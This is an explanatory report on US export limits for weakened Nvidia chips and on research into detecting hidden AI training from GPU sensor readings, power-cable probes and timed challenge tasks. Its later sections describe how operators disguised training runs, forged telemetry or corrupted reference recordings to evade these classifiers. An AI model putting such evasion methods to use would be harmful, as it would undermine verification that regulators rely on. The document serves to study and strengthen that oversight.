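Chip makers routinely disable parts of a chip permanently. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the chip in Nvidia's H100 has 18,432 processing cores in its full design, while the products Nvidia sells have 16,896 or 14,592. Nvidia can therefore permanently disconnect defective cores and still sell the chip, and it can make an export version by disconnecting more. No driver can re-enable those cores, but owners may still be able to get more performance from the remaining ones. Tom's Hardware says that owners of the RTX 4090D, an earlier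 card for China with fewer cores, could make up the lost performance by overclocking.

A software limit can be removed for every owner at once. Nvidia's drivers used to stop RTX 4090 cards from exchanging data directly with one another, which made them less useful for training. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) recounts that a start-up called Tiny Corp. released a modified driver in June 2024 that restored the feature. If the RTX 5090D's limit is also in software, one successful bypass could restore the full 29%. Restoring the V2's missing memory would require rebuilding each card.

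Even without a bypass, the 29% cut does not prevent training. *Puro-2B* (2026) reports training a small language model on a cluster of ordinary RTX 5090s for under $5,090, with the cards running at about 73% of their peak speed. If arithmetic speed were the limiting factor, the same run on RTX 5090Ds would take about 41% longer and cost roughly $7,200 at the same hourly cost per card. A working block on using several cards together would be a far greater obstacle, but that part of the leak is also unproven.

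### Data-centre chips with slower links

Nvidia has sold weakened versions of its data-centre chips to AI companies in China. The first US rule, in October 2022, restricted a chip only if it had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992. To sell in China, Nvidia made the A800, which kept the A100's arithmetic speed but had slower links to other chips. It later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The H800 was also slower at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI.

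Slow links make it harder to combine many chips into one supercomputer, the government's stated concern, but do not affect small jobs. In effect, the government was trying to separate large training runs from other work without inspecting either. This did not work for long. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models on a few thousand H800s and reorganised the work so the slower links mattered less.

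By then the government had changed the rule. The October 2023 version, published in the Federal Register as *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the old test with simpler categories based on TPP and performance density. A chip could no longer qualify for export just by having slow links. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists the A800, the H800 and the RTX 4090 gaming card among the products that Nvidia could no longer sell in China.

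### The H20, a chip better at inference than at training

Nvidia responded with the H20, which can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, about 15% of the H100's and just below the 2,400 at which the next category of the rules begins. The rules did not limit memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more than the H100. According to Somala's *Ban the H20*, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3.4 terabytes a second for the H100.

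The resulting chip, the H20, is poor at training but very good at some inference. Somala reports that it generates up to 20% more tokens a second than the H100 and, when serving few requests at once, has 25% less delay between tokens. This is possible because a GPU typically uses only about 10% of its arithmetic capacity while generating text, against 30% to 50% in training. For an H100, 10% is about 99 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H20's peak is 148 trillion, so it can keep up, and its faster memory gives it the lead. Ning and Wentzlaff modelled chips that comply with the rules, and the best designs beat a restricted chip by 4% at prefill and 27% at decode.

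The H20 is thus fairly close to the inference-only chip that treaty researchers have considered, and its use supports their warning that owners might train on such chips anyway. In November 2024 Tencent, a Chinese internet company, released Hunyuan-Large, one of the best open language models of its time. Tencent states on its project page that it trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code, which pointed to recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs in linked groups of eight. H20s could not be told apart from H100s in the code, so the evidence for the H20 is Tencent's statement. Tencent had an interest in appearing to use legal chips, but it had openly named the restricted A100 in connection with an earlier model, which makes a false statement here less likely.

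A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much a cut like this slows training. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 H800s would take about six days to finish a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would impose its ban. The same number of H20s would take about 39 days, or slightly less if their fast memory helped them run closer to their peak. For a company with enough money and patience, 39 days is an inconvenience. The delay may matter more to a company competing to release models first, particularly as it must also run many experiments before the final training run.

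### Whether the cuts slowed Chinese developers

Gupta and colleagues conclude that limits on hardware are futile. Developers can get more out of weak hardware by using numbers with fewer bits, activating only part of a model for each token and dividing the work better among chips. The H20's large memory made some of this easier for Tencent. Gupta and colleagues also describe companies that stockpiled chips before each new rule, bought restricted ones through intermediaries or rented them from cloud providers. Del Sozzo and colleagues draw a parallel with Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution, which failed to keep the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe.

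These arguments establish that the cuts did not prevent training, but they are less convincing on whether the cuts slowed it. Most of the software improvements also work on faster chips, so a developer with H100s can adopt them and stay ahead. Companies also took the trouble and risk of acquiring smuggled chips, which suggests that they found the legal ones a poor substitute.

Somala attributes DeepSeek's success to how the government first set the limits. Chinese companies had stockpiled H800s before the rule changed in October 2023, and could keep using them afterwards. Somala estimates that export controls take one to two years to have their full effect, and longer for inference, because older chips stay useful for it. Somala also cites an estimate that Nvidia made over a million H20s in 2024, most of them probably for China. A million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s in TPP, but could match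 a million or more H100s at generating text.

China's own chips did not make up for the weakened imports. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and may fall to 2.2% by 2027. The export cuts therefore probably slowed Chinese developers, but nobody can observe what they would have built with full-strength chips, and public evidence isn't enough to estimate the delay.

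The rules have since moved away from weakened chips. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for the H20, then agreed that summer to grant licences. In December 2025 it approved sales of the much faster H200 to selected customers, in return for 25% of the proceeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that Nvidia's best chip, the B300, has 23.6 times the TPP of the H20 but only 3.54 times that of the H200. That is the same gap as under the 2022 rule, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800. Per dollar, the B300's advantage fell from 5.16 times to 2.57 times. The approval does not show how many H200s Chinese companies have received.

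US regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile in late August 2026, still require anyone applying for a licence to export AI chips to state the total TPP of the shipment, and the government generally limits the licence to the quantity on the purchase order. Where each chip ends up matters more once the government decides buyer by buyer, which is one reason for the interest in chips that report their location. Even if location checks were reliable, most Chinese companies could still rent full-strength chips in data centres abroad, because the export controls do not stop them.

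## Detecting training from a chip's own sensors

A regulator enforcing a cap on training would need to know what a chip computes after delivery. The US government doesn't need this information for export licences, which depend on how fast a chip is and who is buying it. The cheapest evidence to collect is telemetry, the readings from a chip's own sensors, because every recent Nvidia GPU has sensors for power draw, temperature and memory use, and data-centre staff already read them to find faults.

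In June 2026, Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia published *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, probably the most extensive public test of whether telemetry can reveal training. They tested both ordinary training and training they had disguised. MIRI has a stake in the answer because its draft treaty depends on distinguishing training from other workloads. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers acknowledges that developers could evade restrictions on training if they could pass it off as something else.

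### An earlier result from MIT

Researchers had already classified workloads from GPU sensors for another purpose. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) wanted to help computing centres match jobs to suitable hardware, so in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* they released recordings of 3,430 labelled jobs from an MIT supercomputer and invited others to write programs to identify them. Each recording contained seven GPU readings, and the jobs used ten neural-network architectures for images, language and graphs. The team's best program identified the type of network 93% of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, raised this to just over 95% by summarising each whole recording instead of one minute of it.

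Heim and colleagues later cited this 95% figure in arguing that cloud providers could probably classify their customers' workloads. It is weak evidence that hidden training can be detected, because every labelled job was a training run and nobody had tried to hide anything. The programs only had to tell one kind of training from another. The figure may also be too high. Many jobs ran on several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues randomly split the 19,481 recordings, each from one GPU, between building the classifier and testing it, so recordings of the same job could end up in both sets. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers had run most of the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups, which makes the data more uniform than a cloud provider's.

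The 2026 workshop paper *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* addressed the governance question more directly. It recorded power readings on a single GPU and built a classifier using only training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models. The classifier rated training of Qwen, Alibaba's family, as similar to Llama training, and rated inference and the training of an image model as less similar. BERT, an older type of language model, fell near the boundary. Nobody tried to disguise the workloads in these tests either.

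### From nine readings to a verdict

Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings once a second through Nvidia's management software:

- how much of the time the processor was busy, and how much of the time the memory was;
- the amount of memory in use;
- power draw and temperature;
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory;
- the data sent to and received from the rest of the computer.

Taking these readings does not noticeably slow the chip. WAVE, an earlier system that used more detailed counters, increased running times by 1,200% to 5,300%. The nine readings contain no code, training data or model weights, so a cloud provider could collect them without seeing its customers' secrets.

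The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre GPU. Of these, 446 were ordinary training, 421 were disguised training and 352 were inference. In the other 185, the GPU was idle or doing other work, such as physics simulation, video rendering or cryptocurrency mining. The runs took about 65 hours in total, an average of less than three minutes each.

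A program cut each run into 30-second windows, starting a new one every 15 seconds, and computed 166 numbers, called features, from each. Most are simple statistics: 13 for each of the nine readings, including the mean, the maximum and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a reading follows its own earlier values. For readings x₁, x₂, … with mean x̄, the autocorrelation at a delay of k seconds is

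r_k = Σ(x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) / Σ(x_t − x̄)²

A job that repeats itself every ten seconds has a high r₁₀, whereas random fluctuations give values near zero. The program calculates this measure for processor activity, power and memory, at delays of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. Other features describe how memory use grows, how often the chip is idle and whether its power draw has a regular rhythm. Readings taken once a second can't directly show a rhythm faster than one cycle every two seconds. Small models often complete a training step in under two seconds, so the classifier must rely on slower changes.

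The classifier is a random forest of 400 decision trees. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about a window's features, such as whether power draw varies by more than a certain amount. To build a tree, the program takes a random sample of labeled windows. At each branch, it considers about 13 randomly chosen features and picks the question that best separates training from everything else. Because of these random choices, the trees make different errors, and averaging their estimates cancels out many of them. Each tree sorts a new window into a group of similar labeled windows, and the share of that group labeled as training is the tree's estimate of the probability of training. The forest averages the 400 estimates and raises an alarm if the result is above a threshold.

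Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with fixed weights, was right 89.8% of the time, against 98.2% for the forest. Much of the evidence must therefore come from combinations of features.

For practical use, Rahman and Tajdari propose two forests in sequence. The first uses all the features to decide whether the work is AI. If it is, the second decides whether it is training or inference. The second forest uses how the readings change over time and leaves out the absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, which vary more from one chip model to another.

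### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar work

The forest correctly labelled 98.2% of windows from runs it was not trained on, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%. The paper presents these as results for undisguised work, but a footnote shows that the test covered 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so it must have included nearly all the disguised ones. The 98.2% therefore combines easy cases with harder ones. It also doesn't measure performance against a new disguise, because the forest was trained on other runs with the same disguises.

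When the data included only undisguised work, the classifier made no mistakes on new runs of programs in its training data. When the researchers left one program out of the training data and tested the classifier on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%.

The classifier handled new chips better than new programs. Rahman and Tajdari built it with recordings from eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this for each model. It scored 100% on eight of them and 99.8% on the B200, according to the paper's table (its text gives 99.4%). Classifiers built from a single GPU model did worse. Those built on one data-centre GPU stayed above 90% accuracy on other data-centre GPUs, but those built on a consumer card often fell below 50% on a data-centre GPU. A verifier would therefore need recordings from several kinds of chip, though perhaps not from every new one. However, the ninth GPU ran many of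 the same programs as the other eight, so the test was easier than deployment in an unfamiliar data centre would be.

A false-positive rate holds only for the kinds of work tested, so the choice of permitted work matters as much as the choice of chips. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test inference servers handling many users at once, which a cap on training should permit. Their categories of training also leave out reinforcement learning, in which a run spends much of its time on inference. All nine chips came from Nvidia, so AI chips from Google, Amazon and Huawei remain untested.

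### Why most alarms could be false

Suppose a verifier observes 10,000 windows and 1% of them contain training. With the published error rates, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100 training windows. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or 303. Roughly a quarter of the 402 alarms would be correct.

In the paper, 97.4% of alarms were right. The classifier was no better there, but training was far more common: the published rates imply that it made up about 54% of the test windows. In general, if a share p of windows contains training, d is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of correct alarms is

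dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

| Share of windows with training | True alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 5,341 | 141 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

Which row applies depends on the site. An AI company's research cluster trains models all the time, while a data centre that has declared only inference should have no training, so its true share would be close to zero. A verifier who checked a chip every 30 seconds would get about 88 false alarms a day if the chip did only permitted work.

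Raising the alarm threshold would reduce this number, but the classifier would miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training might prefer a low threshold, while a cloud provider might prefer a high one.

If errors in successive windows were independent, the verifier could reduce false alarms by investigating only when at least three of five successive windows are flagged. The false-positive rate would drop from 3.06% to about 0.03%, and the verifier would still catch almost all training. If 1% of the five-window groups contained training, about 97% of alarms would be correct.

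The errors are probably far from independent, because a permitted program that resembles training in one window is likely to resemble it in the next. The paper's results support this indirectly, since accuracy stayed between 98.2% and 99.0% as the window grew from 15 seconds to two minutes. If random noise had caused the errors, eight times as much data should have removed most of them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) applied a three-in-five rule to measurements from outside a chip and got one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would still produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, although a rate based on a single alarm is very uncertain.

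If the same few programs keep causing most of the false alarms, an inspector can examine each program once and recognise it afterwards, so the verifier could need far fewer investigations than there are alarms. This would work better at a data centre that runs a stable set of programs than at a cloud provider whose customers bring new ones every day.

Even a correct alarm does not prove a violation, because the classifier estimates whether a chip is training, not how many operations the training run has used. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would allow small training runs, and much of the training at AI companies consists of experiments. Most correct alarms there might therefore come from permitted training, and the verifier would still have to establish which chips were working on the same run and for how long.

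### Five rounds against disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari tested disguised training in five rounds. In each round, they wrote new disguises, measured how often the existing classifier caught them, then added examples of them to its training data and retrained it. A classifier retrained this way is called hardened. They tried 20 families of disguise in all. In the fifth round, the attacker could study the inner workings of the fourth round's classifier.

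| Round | Detection before retraining | After retraining on the same disguises | On disguises left out of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, with inside knowledge | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

Retraining worked every time, but the researchers had written the disguises themselves, so they could retrain the classifier on correctly labelled examples of everything it had missed. A regulator would not receive examples from an evader who had succeeded, and would have to obtain them from inspections, whistleblowers or its own experiments.

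The test in the last column is closer to a regulator's situation. For each family of disguises, Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier from ordinary runs and disguises from other families, then tested it on the family they had left out. The detection rate averaged 95.2% across the 18 families that required no inside knowledge, and 92.2% across all 20.

These averages count every family equally, but a real evader would look for a disguise that works, so the lowest detection rates matter more. Detection was below 90% for five families. The lowest rate, 43%, came from a disguise designed with inside knowledge, but the second lowest, 59%, came from the first round, when the attacker had no such knowledge.

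The 43% is an average, so it doesn't show how detections are spread across runs. If the classifier flags 43% of the windows in every such run, a verifier who watches for long enough would still catch the run, because permitted work triggers an alarm in only about 3% of windows. If it flags some runs almost constantly and others almost never, watching for longer would not reveal the ones it misses.

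Rahman and Tajdari treat the inside knowledge in the fifth round as a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing the classifier. A reply on the online forum LessWrong, *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, argues that such knowledge would be normal under a treaty. States that distrust each other would not accept a secret detector in their data centres, so both sides would be entitled to inspect it. The reply suggests keeping the method public but the timing of measurements secret. Its objection is convincing for treaties, where the 43% to 87% in the last row is a better guide than the 95.2% average. It is weaker for a national regulator or a cloud provider, since either could keep its classifier confidential and retrain it often.

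The most encouraging result for verifiers is that the classifier detected at least 99.6% of training spread over several GPUs, even when the disguise was new. Large models need many chips, so this case matters much more for governance than training on a single GPU. The researchers attribute the result to the regular exchange of data among chips that train together. None of the nine readings measures traffic on the direct links between GPUs, so the classifier presumably detects the exchange through its effects on power draw and activity.

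These tests were far smaller than a frontier training run. No test used more than eight GPUs, all in one machine, and the whole study used about 117 GPU-hours. The smallest run that the draft treaty would ban, at 10²⁴ operations, would take roughly 700,000 GPU-hours on H100s working at 40% of peak speed. In a run of that size, thousands of machines would exchange data over a network, which might make training easier to recognise, but nobody has published a test at that scale.

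The disguises also came from the two people who designed the classifier, so the detection rates only show how well it did against its designers' own ideas. They worked with a standard AI programming framework and did not try specially written low-level code. They published their code and classifier and asked others to try to defeat it, which should eventually produce a less biased test.

Disguises also slow training down. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the overhead would be prohibitive for a frontier run, but they leave measuring the overhead of evasion with inside knowledge to later work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, which used measurements from outside the chip, disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A company in a commercial race might decide against disguising a run, but the LessWrong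 reply points out that actors with other motives can pay more and wait longer.

### Whether physics favours the defender

Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage. They argue that training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same number of tokens, and therefore about three times as much energy. An evader can spread this energy use over time or train less, but can't eliminate it. Rahman and Tajdari expect energy-based features to become more important as evaders learn to defeat other features.

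A monitor can't apply this ratio directly, because the sensors don't count tokens. A chip that trains on some text does about as many operations as a chip that reads three times as much text in users' prompts, and the two could draw about the same power. To use the ratio, the verifier would need a trustworthy count of the tokens the chip had processed, and an operator hiding a training run would have a strong reason to falsify that count.

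The classifier's design also weakens the argument. The researchers added total energy use to the features in the third round, but the two-stage version they propose for practical use removes absolute power levels from the stage that separates training from inference. That stage relies on patterns over time. Physics sets a minimum energy for a given computation, but it does not fix these patterns.

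In another of the paper's experiments, Rahman and Tajdari used an H100 to measure arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory, for 286 set-ups that involved no training. Of these, 101 (35%) fell within the range typical of training, and some of the closest matches came from language models reading prompts. They concluded that a static measure like this is not enough and that a monitor has to follow the readings over time.

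Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, examined the energy argument more directly, asking how much hidden computation a perfect power meter could rule out. They describe a chip's power draw as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r the energy per operation and P₀ the power that the chip uses for everything else. The meter shows only P. If r were a constant, the verifier could calculate F. But r depends on how the work runs, which the operator controls, so the same reading is compatible with very different amounts of computation.

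Using measurements on Nvidia's A100, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that in the worst case a power reading could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared kind of work. This upper limit is deliberately cautious, and it can exceed 100% because the chip performs some kinds of operation faster than others. With a schedule that matched the energy use of honest work, the hidden share was at least 41%. Additional checks, including repeating the declared work under observed conditions, lowered the upper limit to 5.9%, so power readings are much more useful when the verifier has other information.

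Their study is about how much computation took place, not whether it was training, so it does not contradict the detection rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured. But it undermines the claim that energy alone gives the defender a lasting advantage. A classifier can look for the work that training requires and inference doesn't, but only experiments can show how clearly that work appears in readings taken once a second.

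### Three conditions for trusting the readings

All these results depend on the readings being genuine. The sensors seem accurate enough. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a meter at the wall socket during 49 workloads. For ordinary work, each extra watt the GPU reported corresponded to about 0.97 watts at the wall. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) found an even closer match on two other Nvidia GPUs, where reported power accounted for over 99% of the variation in external measurements.

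The wall meter also showed that the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts during some disguised runs, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's sensors had not detected this difference. A verifier who compared the meter's readings with the GPU's might therefore catch disguises that the classifier misses.

Forgery is a more serious problem than inaccurate sensors. The readings pass through software on the operator's computer, and an operator who controls that software could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions that the hardware would have to meet:

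- The monitor must obtain its readings by a route that the operator can't alter. Otherwise the operator could replace the true values before the monitor receives them.
- The chip must sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, in a way that also proves they are fresh. This stops the operator from substituting readings on their way to the verifier, or sending old readings from a permitted job.
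- The monitoring software must be protected, so that the operator can't exchange the classifier for one that labels everything as inference.

Retraining the classifier can't make up for a failure of any of these.

The conditions are easiest to meet in a cloud, where the provider can usually take the readings itself. This is harder if the customer rents whole machines and installs its own operating system, and the provider's readings offer no protection if the provider is hiding a training run.

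When the operator owns the chips, the conditions depend on hardware that Kimpson and colleagues say does not yet exist. Nvidia already sells GPUs with attestation and protected areas for customers' code and data, but according to the LessWrong reply, these features do not protect the telemetry. Vendors would have to extend them, and Nvidia currently has little reason to do so.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* tries to work without trusted readings. It assumes the operator may have tampered with both the computer and the GPU, so it derives its own signals from how long operations take and how the chip uses its memory. It does not report detection or false-positive rates that could be compared with those of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier.

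Rahman has since started to look beyond the chip's own sensors. *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a plan for a follow-up project posted on the research-funding website Manifund, acknowledges that an evader could forge the readings by exploiting weaknesses in Nvidia's software or in any operating system running beside the workload. The budget includes a thermal camera, microphones, magnetic sensors and a probe for measuring electric current.

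## Detecting training from outside the chip

An operator could forge a chip's own sensor readings, and current chips can't attest them, so researchers tested two other approaches in 2026. Simone Gargiulo and Gabriel Kulp measured a chip's power supply with an instrument that a verifier could own (*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*). Saleh Monfared and three colleagues gave the chip timed tasks and used the delays to estimate how busy it was (*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*).

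### A probe on the power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that responds to changes in electric current, around the wires that power an Nvidia H200. The probe doesn't touch the circuit and needs no software on the operator's computer. It took about 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time, whereas Rahman and Tajdari read the built-in sensors once a second. But the probe provides one signal instead of the sensors' nine, and it misses the steady part of the current.

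The researchers made 930 recordings of ordinary work. They recorded each of 17 open language models, which had 4 billion to 21 billion weights, 10 times during inference and 30 times during training. The training included full fine-tuning, low-rank adaptation, and fine-tuning that processes several batches before each weight update. The other 250 recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, random-number generation and an idle chip. The researchers reloaded the model for every recording so that traces of earlier work could not affect the result.

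The weight update was the most recognisable part of training, although it accounts for very little of the arithmetic. The forward and backward passes consist mainly of matrix products. A typical batch in these tests had 4,096 tokens (eight texts of 512), so in the forward pass each weight took part in that many multiplications and about as many additions. This keeps the arithmetic circuits busy and the current fairly even.

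The update does very little arithmetic on a lot of data. In Adam, a common update method, the chip reads four numbers for each weight: the weight, its gradient and two running averages of past gradient data. It performs about a dozen operations and writes three numbers back. If each number takes two bytes, the chip moves 14 bytes per weight. An H200 could perform roughly 200 operations in the time it takes to move one byte, so most of its arithmetic circuits are idle during the update, and the current dips. For a model with 8 billion weights, the chip must move 112 gigabytes, which takes at least 23 milliseconds. A fast probe can detect such a dip, which a sensor read once a second would miss.

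The classifier uses two random forests in sequence, much like the one Rahman and Tajdari propose. Of its 30 features, 22 describe how the signal is spread across frequencies and eight describe how it changes over time. None depends on the absolute strength of the current. Almost all the useful signal was below 20,000 cycles a second, and accuracy stayed between 92% and 95% at the three lowest sampling rates tested, so a much slower instrument might be enough.

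### Accuracy on ordinary work

The classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings from models that were not in its training data. Because 55% of all the recordings were of training, a program that always answered "training" would have been right 55% of the time. The researchers therefore also report an F1 score, which combines two measures for each category:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is precision, the share of recordings assigned to a category that belong there. R is recall, the share of recordings in that category that the classifier identifies, which for training is the detection rate. The macro-averaged F1 score is the mean of the F1 scores for training, inference and non-AI work, so the 170 inference recordings together count as much as the 510 training recordings. The classifier scored 0.955 out of 1, while the program that always answered "training" would have scored 0.24.

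All the inference recordings were of models reading prompts (prefill). This makes the comparison demanding, because prefill involves much the same arithmetic as the forward pass in training. But none of the models generated text, which commercial inference services spend much of their time doing. Text generation, like the weight update in training, leaves the arithmetic circuits waiting for memory, so the 97% figure may not hold for it.

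### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four tactics on each of the 17 models. They built the classifier in three ways: from ordinary recordings alone, from ordinary recordings and the three tactics not being tested, and from all four tactics but without the model being tested. The table gives detection rates as 95% confidence intervals, which reflect the differences between models.

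| Type of training | Ordinary recordings only | Other three tactics included | All four tactics included, new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| First tactic | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second tactic | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Third tactic | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Fourth tactic | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Fourth tactic, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

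The classifier had more trouble with unfamiliar tactics than with unfamiliar models, so the middle column, which tests unfamiliar tactics, matters most to a verifier.

The added rule raised detection of the fourth tactic to at least 98% by searching for the brief dip in current that a weight update causes. If the dip is deep enough and has the right mix of frequencies, the rule changes the label from inference to training. The depth threshold was set at the lowest value that caused no new false alarms on the ordinary recordings, so the rule appears to add no false alarms when tested on those same recordings.

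In a fairer test in the paper's appendix, the researchers set the threshold on some of the recordings and counted false alarms on the others. The rule raised the false-positive rate by 0.6, 2.5 and 1.4 percentage points for the three versions of the classifier, in the order of the table's columns. The version with the 98% detection rate had the 2.5-point increase. If a verifier checked a chip every five seconds, that increase would mean about 430 more false alarms a day on a chip that did only permitted work.

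The 98% is also a weaker result than the 99% for the other tactics. The classifier's training data did not include the fourth tactic, but the researchers had already studied it when they designed the rule. Nobody yet knows how the rule would perform against a disguise designed to defeat it.

### What disguise costs in time

The estimate that a disguised run takes 1.4 to 3.3 times as long comes from tests on four of the models. In those tests, disguised training processed 28.1% to 69.3% fewer training tokens a second than undisguised full fine-tuning. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, which would take 5,000 H100s about six days, would take them 8 to 19 days if disguised.

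For a run of that size, the delay might not deter a government. It is more serious for a run 100 times larger, which would take about 19 months on the same chips if done openly and two to five years if disguised. The operator could avoid the delay by using 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips, but would have to obtain, power and hide the extra ones.

The tactic that was hardest to detect reduced training speed by 34% to 69%. It also restricts which weights the training can change, so a developer might not get the model it wanted. For three of the four tactics, training speed fell least on the largest of the four models, GPT-OSS 20B. Frontier models are much larger, so disguising their training might slow it less. But four models are too few to establish a trend, and GPT-OSS 20B differs from the other three in design.

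### Checking for declared work instead of training

Kimpson tested the same approach in November 2026, with a similar probe on an H200 but different recording equipment and a much smaller language model. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of the classifier from Gargiulo and Kulp's published recordings and applied them to new ones. Both versions recognised all the undisguised training and never mistook text generation, which Gargiulo and Kulp had not recorded, for training. The hardened version also caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it labelled every recording of prompt reading as training. The other version, built only from ordinary recordings, made that mistake 2.4% of the time and missed one of the three shared runs completely.

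Kimpson's test is not an exact replication. Its version of the method reached 91% accuracy on Gargiulo and Kulp's own recordings, compared with their 97%, and differences in equipment may explain some of the false alarms. A real verifier would also face such differences unless every site had identical instruments.

Kimpson's main proposal does not need examples of training. The operator declares every workload it intends to run, and the verifier records each one under supervision. A program then raises an alarm when the current no longer resembles those recordings. The program detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The disguises were not designed to defeat this program, and they did not include the tactic that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect.

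There was only one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for most of that time and generated text for only about half an hour. There were no false alarms during that half hour, which was too short to rule out a rate of up to six an hour.

This method also depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the program flagged all prompt reading. With a short reference recorded on one day, it flagged 29% of the same model's text generation on other days. An operator who corrupted the reference could cause a worse failure, because the program might then miss hidden training without flagging any declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recordings, spread them over several sessions and regularly test the program with work they know to be training.

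An alarm means only that the chip ran something undeclared, which could be a physics simulation. This ambiguity may be acceptable at a site that serves a few fixed models, but hardly at a cloud provider.

### Timed tasks for an untrusted chip

Monfared and colleagues trust neither the host computer nor the GPU, so they use no sensor readings. A challenger sends the chip a task that requires a known amount of work, checks the answer and measures how long the chip took. If the chip is also running another job, the two jobs compete for its circuits and the answer arrives late.

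Three of the four tests measure computing capacity. One is a hash search like the one in cryptocurrency mining. Another is a long chain of squarings, each of which needs the previous result, so extra circuits can't speed up a single chain. The third multiplies large matrices on the same tensor units that AI models use.

For example, if the chip in the hash search tries R numbers a second and each has a probability p of success, the search takes 1/(Rp) seconds on average. If other work takes half of the chip's capacity, R halves and the average time doubles. Individual searches vary widely by chance, but the average of n searches has a relative error of about 1/√n, or 22% for the 20 searches that the paper suggests as a minimum. A verifier would therefore notice a large hidden job quickly but would need many more searches to detect a small one.

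For the matrix test, the challenger needs a quick way to check the answer. Suppose the chip returns C as the product of matrices A and B. The challenger picks a random list r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, allowing for rounding. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes far less arithmetic than multiplying two matrices. For the matrices in the H100 tests, which had 32,768 rows and columns, five such checks take about a two-thousandth of the arithmetic in the full product. The chance that a wrong answer passes all five is at most 1 in 32.

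In the fourth test, the challenger fills 60 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a hash that requires reading it. The answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host computer's memory instead. The researchers saw such a delay when they ran Qwen2.5-72B, a model too large to fit on the chip beside the data.

Larger language models also caused longer delays in the hash and matrix tests. But all these experiments ran only inference, and there is no obvious reason why a training job would delay the answers differently from an inference job that uses the same circuits equally. The signals show that a chip is active and roughly how active, but not what it is being used for. The paper leaves alarm thresholds to future work.

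These tests don't rely on the operator's sensors, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that the tasks still run on the operator's hardware. The tasks can distinguish one GPU model from another, but not two chips of the same model, so a correct, on-time answer doesn't prove which chip produced it.

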